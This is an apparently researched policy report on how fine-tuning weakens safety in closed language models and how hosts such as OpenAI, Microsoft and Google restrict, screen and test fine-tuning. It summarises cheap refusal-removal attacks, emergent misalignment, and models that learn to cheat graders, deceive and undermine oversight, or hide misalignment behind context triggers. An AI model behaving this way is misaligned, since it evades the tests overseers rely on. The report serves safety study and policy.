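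Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's platform within about two months of its opening. Their refusal test had 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, so it leaves out milder failures.

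In one arm of the experiment, the training file held ten openly harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and the model went through them five times. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.8 per cent (6 of the 330 test instructions) to 88.8 per cent (293). The job cost less than $0.20. Using 100 examples raised the rate only slightly further, to 91.8 per cent. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the model had largely stopped refusing harmful requests rather than just memorising ten bad answers.

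In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday questions and tasks with helpful answers. One pass through the data raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent with Alpaca and from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent with Dolly. The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own standing instructions to the model. This test matters more for ordinary customers, who have no reason to expect that helpful answers will make their models less safe. Adding 500 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data reduced the loss of safety but did not prevent it.

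After harmless tuning, malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker safety categories, so an average over all categories could understate the risk to a bank. Higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples for each change to the weights) generally did more damage in parallel tests on Llama 2, a model with downloadable weights. GPT-3.5 Turbo's customers could then set only the number of passes through the training data, but hosts have since let customers adjust the learning rate as well.

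These results are now mainly of historical interest. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about them before publication, and OpenAI may have changed its safeguards in response.

### Later refusal tests on closed models

The result for harmful data also held for a stronger model, GPT-4. In 2024, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues removed its safeguards by fine-tuning it on 340 harmful examples, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025).

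Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, tuned GPT-4o mini on harmless data, using 14,624 examples from Alpaca in one run ($17.42) and the same number from Dolly in another ($37.95). They tested the tuned models with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. After five passes through the data, the tuned models fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than the base model. Two small open models tuned on the same collections fulfilled substantially more.

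The GPT-4o mini experiment measured OpenAI's whole service, including its safeguards, so it doesn't show that the model's weights resist fine-tuning. The log of one job shows that OpenAI spent about 13 minutes evaluating the new model against its usage policies before enabling it, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added further protection during training or while the model was answering. OpenAI also flagged their account partway through the tests for generating political campaign text, almost certainly because one category of SORRY-Bench asks for it, and they had to drop those ten requests from the remaining runs. Customers buy the service with these safeguards, but the result would not apply to the same model on another company's cloud unless that company had equivalent ones.

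A model that refuses most requests can still do harm with the few it answers, and the refusal rate does not measure how severe that harm is. When the tuned GPT-4o mini did answer requests for hate speech, some of its answers were more toxic than any the base model gave, including a threat to kill someone for voting.

Results also varied between runs. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of each model with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed (the number that determines chance events such as the order of the examples). In the most extreme case, copies of a small Llama model fulfilled from 73 to 82 per cent of the unsafe requests. Scores also varied widely among the GPT-4o mini copies. If a host sets a pass mark and tests each model only once, some models may pass or fail by chance.

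### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a different kind of loss of safety. They tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the publisher's summary of the journal version, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as suggesting that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this spread from a narrow task to unrelated ones emergent misalignment.

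They also ran a control that kept the insecure training answers but had the user ask for insecure code for educational purposes. These models appeared normal, which suggested that the harm came from the implied intent to deceive the user rather than from the flawed code itself. That result now looks weaker, because Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational.

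Other kinds of bad data have the same effect. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, and found higher rates of misalignment than with insecure code, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School notes that misalignment rates in Betley's study reached about 50 per cent in newer, more capable models. He adds that a model misaligned in this way may still refuse openly harmful requests, so a refusal test could miss the problem.

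Hardly any customer would deliberately train a model on bad advice, but some have poor records. A bank's old support chats, for example, may include wrong answers from badly trained staff. To estimate how much bad data causes misalignment, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of correct and incorrect answers (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75 per cent of the code was insecure. A bank with a few wrong answers per hundred chats would be well below both figures, although Wang and colleagues warn that neither figure is a minimum.

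### How easily further training reverses it

Wang and colleagues also tested whether emergent misalignment is permanent. They took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code, four examples per step. After 35 steps, its misalignment rate had fallen to 0.1 per cent, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps. Thirty-five steps amount to 140 examples, though the paper gives 120 in its text and 200 in its overview. All three figures are a small fraction of the 6,000 examples that caused the misalignment. In a broader test, every type of misaligned behaviour declined, but some had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

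Dubiński and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the repair is complete. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Afterwards, the models could pass the standard misalignment test, but they gave misaligned answers again when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code data.

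Mixing harmless data in from the start had a similar result. When 20 per cent of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 22.3 per cent when the prompt had the coding format. For GPT-4.1, the rate in the coding format was 31.2 per cent. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. This model answered ordinary questions normally, but gave a misaligned answer 8.7 per cent of the time when asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip. It did as well as the untuned model on a standard test of truthfulness, so a customer checking only the quality of the answers would not have noticed the misalignment.

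A customer is at risk if its product puts every question into the same template as its training data, because a general safety test would then examine the model under conditions that the product's users never encounter.

The table lists the main results from closed models. Wang and colleagues had insider access to the models, while all the other studies used OpenAI's hosted platform.

| Study | Model and training data | Size and cost | Measure | Result |
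|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo; openly harmful answers | 10 examples; under $0.20 | Answers with the top harm score, 330 harmful requests | 1.8% before, 88.8% after |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo; Alpaca and Dolly | One pass through each collection | Same | Alpaca: 5.5% before, 31.8% after. Dolly: 4.5% before, 23.9% after |
| Fraser and colleagues | GPT-4o mini; Alpaca and Dolly | 14,624 examples each; $17.42 and $37.95 | Unsafe requests fulfilled, out of 440 | Lower after tuning |
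| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o; 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | One pass | Misaligned answers to innocent questions | Below 0.4% normally, 22.3% in the coding format |
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o; insecure code | 6,000 examples | Misaligned answers to innocent questions | 0% before, about 20% after |
| Wang and colleagues | Misaligned GPT-4o; secure code | 120 to 200 examples | Misaligned answers to 44 prompts | 0.1% after |

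### Harmless data from medicine, law and finance

Customers with accurate data from their own field most need to know how much safety they lose by fine-tuning. The most direct evidence on a closed model comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on correct answers in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, with 6,000 questions in each. None of these models became broadly misaligned, while every model trained on incorrect answers to the same questions did. However, the study tested for misalignment, so it does not show whether the models trained on correct answers refused as many harmful requests as before.

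Refusal tests on open models suggest that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small Llama model tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model refused 87.0 per cent of harmful requests in the HarmBench test before tuning and 57.5 per cent afterwards, when it also began to explain how to make illegal substances. Its score on medical exam questions changed little, from 52.5 to 50.6 per cent, so a clinic that tested only medical knowledge would have missed the loss of refusals. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), a larger Llama model also refused fewer harmful requests after training on medical questions. After training on a general collection of instructions, it refused only 60.5 to 65.5 per cent of them.

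Medical tuning does not always reduce safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several published medical models with the general models they came from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The difference suggests that how developers tune a model affects its safety at least as much as the subject does.

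Even misalignment tests sometimes find a problem after harmless training. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, tested models tuned on data expressing either aesthetic preferences or a taste for toilet humour and the like. The models gave misaligned answers 5.88 and 4.52 per cent of the time, respectively. Earlier work had found 4.01 per cent after training on deliberately misaligned code, so the harmless data did about as much damage by this measure. Wang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned after five to ten steps of training on harmless text written by people. It is hard to tell in such cases whether the model has become malicious or merely worse at answering.

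A clinic tuning a closed model should therefore expect it to refuse fewer harmful requests, though the drop may not be as large as in *SafeTune*. The open models in these tests were small, and no host tested them or filtered their answers. It is unconfirmed how many refusals GPT-4.1 or a current Gemini model loses after training on accurate medical, legal or financial data.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning

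How reinforcement fine-tuning affects safety depends heavily on what the grader rewards. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with graders that rewarded either accurate or inaccurate answers in four fields: code, health, law and car maintenance. Rewarding inaccurate answers caused significant misalignment in many of these fields. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that OpenAI had trained without safety data, so the safety training seems to have given some protection.

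The result is striking because the model wrote its own answers and received only a score from the grader, yet still became misaligned. In supervised training, the model copies thousands of bad answers in full, so some of the misalignment could come from the text itself.

*Bait* (2026) reports that its own study and four concurrent ones on harmful rewards for AI agents all found reinforcement learning more destructive than harmful supervised training. After reinforcement learning, the model loses its safeguards but keeps its abilities, so it can carry out a harmful task competently. Giving customers reinforcement fine-tuning is therefore riskier than giving them supervised fine-tuning, at least where they can write their own graders.

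Fine-tuning may not reduce safety at all when it uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the model's answers are correct, as with maths problems. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that this kind of training improved reasoning without reducing safety, and offers a theoretical account of why this can happen. One plausible reason is that the model trains on answers it wrote itself, which change its behaviour less than someone else's text would.

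Wang and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, by earning the reward without solving the problem, did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. A customer could cause this by accident, by writing a grader that is easy to cheat.

### Why fine-tuning weakens refusals

One explanation is that a refusal depends heavily on how an answer begins. A model nearly always refuses after writing "I can't help with" and usually complies after writing "Sure, here is". The experiments above did not test this directly, but it would help explain why a small amount of data can do so much damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. Qi and colleagues inferred from their results that safety training makes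 only fairly superficial changes to a model.

An invented example shows why a modest change can have a large effect. Suppose that a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 98 per cent of the time and with "Sure" 2 per cent of the time. The odds of a refusal are 49 to 1, so the model's internal scores for the two openings differ by ln 49, or about 3.9. Training on thousands of helpful examples, none of which opens with a refusal, raises the score for "Sure" relative to the score for a refusal. A relative rise of 3 cuts the refusal rate to 71 per cent, and a rise of 5 cuts it to 25 per cent, even if the model has learned nothing new about the harmful subject.

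*DataShield* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that harmless data can make a model less safe by making it more inclined to comply in general. Its method measures how training data shifts relative to an internal direction associated with compliance, and the paper reports that this identifies the riskier parts of Alpaca and Dolly before training.

Experiments on open models have shown more directly that particular weights matter. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed a set of weights linked to harmful answers and then tuned the models on Dolly. On a scale from 0 to 1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.300 for harmfulness after ordinary tuning and 0.036 with the weights removed first. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.224 and 0.153. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the weights changed the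 outcome, though the effect was much smaller in the larger model. *SafeTune* likewise recovered some of the lost refusals by moving some weights back towards their earlier values.

Researchers are less sure why harmless data shifts these weights. Qi and colleagues suggested two causes: the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be more helpful may make it less cautious. Fraser and colleagues tested part of this by tuning a small Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. It lost far less safety than when it trained on other people's answers to the same questions. The main cause was therefore something in the content or style of the new answers, rather than the training process alone. It remains unclear which features of the answers do the damage and whether "forgetting" is the right word for it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*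 (2026) raises the possibility that forgetting also contributes to emergent misalignment.

### Characters inside the model

Insecure code contains no views on enslaving humans, so emergent misalignment needs a further explanation. Wang and colleagues looked for one inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad data. They then artificially strengthened each one and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

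The most powerful feature, which the researchers named the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. Its activity separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. o3-mini models that had learned to give bad advice sometimes named a morally dubious character in their written reasoning, for example a "bad boy persona". Several other features in the top ten respond to sarcasm.

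Wang and colleagues infer from this that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Training on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, because that is an easy way to make the bad answers more probable, and the model also takes on the character's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in normal models by strengthening single features. The web documents that activated these features most often told stories of villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant structure can be found in a model before any harmful fine-tuning.

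Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this account. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, they could predict how malicious an answer would be from the question's distance to the training data in the base model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. They found no single direction of misalignment that carried over from one tuned model to another, and conclude that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona.

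The experiments show that certain features can cause and suppress misaligned answers, but not that fine-tuning works mainly through those features. Strengthening a feature by hand shows what effects it can have without establishing what happened in training. Li and colleagues' distance measure also explains why the fish-recipe model misbehaved only when the question was about the sea, which a single, permanent change of character would not explain. Dubiński and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the model acquires a character that appears only in certain contexts.

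In Wang and colleagues' tests, the toxic persona became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before the misalignment test detected anything. If that holds for other models, a host could detect problems that a customer cannot, because the customer has no access to the model's internals.

### Weighing the evidence

Nearly all of these rates come from AI judges. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the usual rule for misalignment tests. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Wang and colleagues used a stricter judge than Betley and colleagues and checked a sample of its verdicts by hand, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable.

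*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions. When the researchers measured eight behaviours separately, models with similar overall rates behaved quite differently, and a low overall rate could hide a large change in one behaviour. A contract clause that caps "the misalignment rate" at 1 per cent would mean little unless it named the questions and the judge.

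The tests are better for comparing a tuned model with its base model than for predicting harm, because their questions are not typical of what customers' users ask. Betley's standard test has eight open questions, and Wang and colleagues chose 44 prompts because they might bring out misaligned behaviour. A 20 per cent rate on such a test does not mean that one in five job seekers using Indeed's tuned model would have received a malicious message.

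Models also differ in how they react. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, points out that in Betley's experiments small models changed little and more capable ones were more prone to the effect. Misalignment is also harder to measure when answers merely repeat the training task. A model trained on insecure code may reply to a personal question with more code, which Wang and colleagues did not count as misaligned. They give this as one likely reason their code-trained models had lower rates of misalignment than those trained on bad advice.

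The largest gap in the evidence is about real harm. There is no confirmed case of safety erosion in a customer's hosted model injuring someone or causing a serious loss. Harm may be rare, host safeguards may catch most of it, or nobody may be tracing bad answers back to a training file. Carrasco-Farré considers the risk low for the general public but higher for organisations that tune models or buy tuned models from others, which seems fair. The evidence shows that a developer selling fine-tuning can foresee a loss of safety, but not how often its customers' users will suffer from it.

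Most of the closed models in these experiments are also being retired. OpenAI said it would shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o3-mini in October 2026. It is unconfirmed whether Microsoft's existing customers can still tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4.1 is the only tested model that clearly remains available for tuning, both on Microsoft's platform and to OpenAI's active existing customers. None of the experiments used the Gemini models that Google now offers for tuning, so a company that tunes one has to rely on Google's own tests or compare the base and tuned versions itself.

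## Choosing which models and customers get fine-tuning

A host first decides which models customers may fine-tune and who may become a customer. Price will not keep bad actors out, since removing most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals cost under $0.20 in 2023. From least to most strict, the host's options for each model are to open fine-tuning to anyone, ask for a payment history or proof of identity, approve customers individually, have its own staff run each project, or offer no fine-tuning at all.

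### From open sign-up to no fine-tuning

With open sign-up, anyone who has an account and can pay may start a fine-tuning job. This excludes almost nobody, but it also prevents little misuse, because a customer whose account the host closes can open another. OpenAI's self-serve platform worked roughly this way until May 2026. For most of Microsoft's tunable models, *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists little more than an Azure cloud subscription as a requirement, and a subscription costs nothing to create. Google appears to take a similar approach, since its tunable Gemini models are generally available.

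Requiring a payment history makes misuse a little more expensive. If a host required $50 of earlier spending, the cost of the $0.20 attack would rise to about $50, which is still trivial for a criminal group. Identity checks are more effective because they let the host ban a person or company, not just an email address. Neither measure stops an honest customer from accidentally weakening a model. Both make access harder for students and new companies, and identity checks also exclude people whose documents the host does not accept. It is unconfirmed which hosts now require identity checks specifically for fine-tuning.

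Under individual approval, the host asks what the customer wants to build before it grants access. Microsoft (2026) says it does this for GPT-5, though its criteria are unconfirmed. OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning in a similar way, starting with a research programme in December 2024, as The Decoder reports. Thomson Reuters took part in OpenAI's closed previews and used the method to analyse legal documents, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*.

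Approval keeps out anonymous customers and gives the host a stated purpose to compare with the training file. If a customer approved to sort insurance claims uploads questions about viruses, the host has a reason to stop the job. But approval does not prevent honest mistakes, and someone who steals an approved customer's login gets that customer's access. Approval also favours large companies over small firms and independent researchers, who may struggle to get the host's attention.

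Checking customers takes far less work than checking jobs. If a host has 5,000 customers who run a total of 300,000 jobs, and each review takes two hours, reviewing every customer once would take one person about six years of work, which a large company could manage with a small team. Reviewing every job would take about 350 years of work. Customers can also add their own checks. On Microsoft's platform, for example, a company can let some employees train models but allow only those with a more senior role to deploy them.

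Customers have a much harder time hiding harmful training when the provider's staff run the project, as OpenAI's did for SK Telecom and Harvey. Very few customers can get this service because it takes so much of the engineers' time. The closure of OpenAI's platform applies to self-serve jobs, and it is unconfirmed whether the company still accepts new custom projects.

A host that offers no fine-tuning prevents customers from using it to weaken a closed model, but also shuts out every customer who needs a tuned one. Some of them will download an open model and train it where no host can check the data or the result. Google appears to have withheld fine-tuning from its Gemini 4 models, though not from some smaller ones.

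### OpenAI's closure

OpenAI is closing its platform in stages. The dates below come from its November 2026 list of retirements, except those for the October shutdowns, which come from the August version.

| Date | What changes at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run a fine-tuning job can no longer start one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start jobs |
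| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their tuned versions |

The July rule depends on a customer's recent use of a tuned model, not on how many models it has trained. A tax adviser that used its tuned model only from January to April would have lost the right to start fine-tuning jobs, even if it had trained dozens of models. OpenAI does not say whether it checked the 60-day period only on 2 July or still checks it, so a customer planning a final job should keep its tuned model in use.

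The closing dates for new jobs did not change between August and November, but on 14 October OpenAI announced the January shutdown of the last four models in the table. OpenAI had promised to keep tuned models running until their base models retired, so a model trained on 6 January would run for about eight days. In early December, Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) still listed the January shutdown.

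OpenAI also gave only three months' notice, when its usual minimum is six. It gave no reason, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), so the short notice is not evidence of a safety problem. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to developers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but it is unconfirmed whether it would do this for a fine-tuned model.

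Self-serve customers cannot retrain on a newer OpenAI model. OpenAI never added the GPT-5 family to its public list of tunable models, and Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reports that the company will add no models while it closes the platform. The newest models these customers could ever tune therefore date from April 2025.

OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, which Sawers quotes. It said that its newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so it sees "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI has given no other reason, including safety. Some customers guessed at other motives. One, in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether OpenAI wanted to save money. Another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, suggested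 that it was short of computing power.

The stated reason is plausible for customers who tuned a model mainly for consistent format or tone, but less convincing for those who needed fast answers. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models that shut down in January. Luna costs less per token than any of them, according to Digital Matters, but by default it reasons before answering, which can slow its answers and raise the total cost. A retailer that tuned GPT-4.1 mini to sort complaints should compare the time and cost of sorting each complaint, not just the price per token.

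The replacements may not last long either. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.4 nano to customers who would lose their tuned GPT-4.1 nano models in October. By November, it had scheduled GPT-5.4 nano to shut down on 1 April 2027.

### The same models on Microsoft's platform

OpenAI's decision closes its own service, but Microsoft can still offer OpenAI's models for tuning. Microsoft had already decided to support tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for longer because, it said, some customers did not have time to retrain and test a replacement in the few months before retirement. davevoutila reports that hundreds of Microsoft customers were using tuned versions of the two models when the company extended training in February 2026.

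In February, Microsoft gave dates for ending training and shutting down the tuned versions. By June, it had postponed both by about six months. The table compares its June schedule with OpenAI's dates.

| Model | Last new jobs at OpenAI | Tuned versions stop at OpenAI | Last new jobs at Microsoft, existing customers | Tuned versions stop at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | By April 2026, according to Microsoft | 14 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 or later | 1 October 2027 |
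| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 6 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 | 14 April 2027 or later | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 at the latest | 23 October 2026 | 14 April 2027 or later | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 at the latest | 23 October 2026 | 16 April 2027 or later | 16 October 2027 |
| GPT-5 | Never publicly offered | None | Approved customers only; no separate date | No separate date |

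A customer with a tuned GPT-4.1 model could therefore lose it at OpenAI in January while a competitor keeps an equivalent model running at Microsoft for another nine months. The platforms differ even more on GPT-5. OpenAI never let the public tune it and planned to shut down the base model on 11 December 2026, while Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning to approved customers. Microsoft's offer may not last long either, because its June schedule had GPT-5 retiring on 6 February 2027.

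Most OpenAI customers who have never tuned a model at Microsoft are too late to move there. Under Microsoft's June schedule, new customers could tune each older model only until the base model was retired, which for GPT-4.1 was 14 October 2026. OpenAI announced the shutdown of its own GPT-4.1 that same day, so a customer who learned of it from the announcement had no time to qualify if Microsoft kept to its schedule.

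Access can also depend on how the provider defines an existing customer. For base models being retired, Microsoft checks whether a particular Azure subscription has ever deployed that version of the model, so a new subscription in the same company does not inherit access. Fine-tuning has a separate schedule, and it is unconfirmed whether Microsoft uses the same definition there. A company should ask Microsoft before it reorganises its cloud accounts.

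Because of Microsoft's later dates, tuned GPT-4o models will still be running, rather than already retired as under the February schedule, when the EU's documentation duties begin to apply to older models on 2 August 2027. OpenAI, as the likely provider, may then have to document a model that customers can tune only on Microsoft's platform, and it will depend on Microsoft for information about the tuned versions.

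Customers have other options besides OpenAI's models. Sawers reported in May 2026 that they could still tune Google's Gemini on Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. It is unconfirmed which Claude models Amazon now offers for tuning. Digital Matters expects the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's tunable models, to double in January. Customers should check whether the increase also applies to tuned versions.

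### What the rules require of the host

None of the laws covered in earlier sections specifies which customers a host should accept. The state frontier laws and the EU duties for models with systemic risk require the developer to manage the risks of whatever access it grants, but largely let the developer choose how.

Official guidance may be more specific. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. We have not confirmed what the draft recommends for customers who want to fine-tune a closed model, or whether NIST has finalized it.

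Companies' safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, describe how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Whether the current versions set conditions for customers' fine-tuning is unconfirmed. Someone judging a host should look in its framework for a commitment about who may tune which models, because a general promise to release models safely does not show that the company considered what happens when customers retrain them.

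### Arguments for keeping and restricting access

Fine-tuning is most valuable to customers who have knowledge that was missing from the model's original training. Rohan Pandey, a researcher at OpenAI, expected reinforcement fine-tuning to be especially useful to specialised start-ups with rare data, according to The Decoder. Better instruction-following does not help much if the model has never seen the relevant material. A customer can put some of that material in the prompt, but Microsoft notes that tuning allows more examples than fit in one request. Tuning can also shorten prompts and speed up answers.

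Fine-tuning access also lets outsiders study how closed models behave. Most of the experiments on safety loss in closed models used OpenAI's hosted platform, and some exposed risks that ordinary customers would not have noticed. After 6 January 2027, outside researchers will not be able to run new versions of those experiments there and will have to rely on companies' own reports or on open models. A host that restricts fine-tuning could keep a separate programme for researchers, with limits on how they use the tuned models.

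The main argument for restriction is that fine-tuning can remove safeguards cheaply, sometimes without the customer knowing. Fine-tuning also takes a lot of work for what many customers get from it. Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, argues in Sawers's article that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both sellers and users compared with better prompts, tools and quality control. Jeremy Howard, one of the method's pioneers, said in 2023 that he still didn't know how to fine-tune language models properly.

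Demand for fine-tuning seems to be concentrating in a few companies. Laurie Voss, who works at the software company Arize, observes that a few companies with specialist teams train models more than ever, while most others improve the prompts and tools around a model instead. With fewer customers, platforms have less reason to sell fine-tuning to everyone and can more easily approve customers individually. But an approval process may overlook a small hospital or law firm with unusual data.

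Restricting fine-tuning of a closed model prevents more misuse when that model is much more capable in a dangerous field than the open models attackers can tune without a host. This is a good reason to set access by model. A host could reasonably let identified customers use supervised fine-tuning on its weaker models, but require approval for its most capable models and for reinforcement fine-tuning with the customer's own grader, which is riskier.

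## Screening the training data and testing the result

A host can check a customer's training file before the job starts, test the tuned model before release, and filter prompts and answers while people use the model. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists these as the current ways of detecting harmful fine-tuning. Microsoft documents all three. OpenAI describes its tests and monitoring, and customers' error messages show that it also screens files. Google documents filters and monitoring, but it is unconfirmed whether it screens customers' files for harmful content or tests tuned Gemini models for safety.

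The checks are suited to catching openly harmful fine-tuning jobs, such as the one that used ten examples to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. They are much less effective when the harm isn't visible in the training data, and they also block some honest customers.

### Checking the training file

Microsoft gives the clearest account of data screening. A 2025 version of its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. The check runs while the platform imports the data. If it finds content above a set severity, the whole job fails, and the customer gets a message naming the categories and is not charged. Customers cannot change the severity level, even if they have adjusted the filters on their other models. It is unconfirmed whether the same rules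 now apply to GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5.

Failing the whole job over flagged examples is simple, but it can reject harmless data. A bank that uploads 50,000 support chats will probably have some in which an angry customer threatens the staff. The model learns to write the staff's replies, so these chats would not teach it to make threats, but a screen that checks the whole conversation may still flag them.

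OpenAI rejects some files with an "unsafe training file" error, but how it decides is unconfirmed. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that almost every line of a file passed OpenAI's public tool for classifying harmful text, yet the fine-tuning job failed. The customer wondered whether OpenAI adds up the risk across all the examples. That would be sensible, because 5,000 violent scenes in a publisher's file could change the model even if one would matter little. But customers would need to know the rule to prepare their files for it.

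Google can drop individual examples from a customer's training data instead of refusing the whole job. Google Cloud's developer documentation describes a count of dropped examples and a reason for each. A customer that ignores the count may not realise that its model trained on less data than it uploaded. It is unconfirmed whether harmful content is one of the reasons. Google Cloud's December 2025 guide to supervised tuning limits file size and allows up to 10 million text examples in one job, far too many for people to read, but it mentions no safety check.

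In reinforcement fine-tuning, the host has to check the grader as well as the prompts. A host can read a grader written as a rubric or as code. If the grader runs on the customer's server, as Google allows, the host sees only the scores. It could compare a sample of those scores with its own assessment of the same answers and have a person review the job if the two differ sharply.

When a cloud company hosts the fine-tuning, the model's original developer may have no part in screening the data. Microsoft promises customers that OpenAI cannot see their training data, prompts or outputs. This protects customers' business secrets but leaves OpenAI dependent on Microsoft's checks.

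### Testing the finished model

Most of the 13 categories in OpenAI's safety test concern hateful, violent or sexual content, self-harm, and instructions for illegal acts. OpenAI defines four of them (advice, propaganda, sensitive data and highly sensitive data) mainly by referring to its own policies, so a customer has to read those policies to know what the test covers. If OpenAI blocks a model, the customer learns which categories it failed and can look up the details in the job's record. OpenAI's guide does not give the pass marks. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations.

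Microsoft's test simulates conversations with the tuned model and measures how often its answers contain the same four kinds of harm that Microsoft screens for in the training file. If the rate is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model and does not pay for the training. The service keeps only the final verdict, "deployable or not deployable", and Microsoft still described it this way in May 2026. An auditor could later confirm from that record that a model passed, but not by how much.

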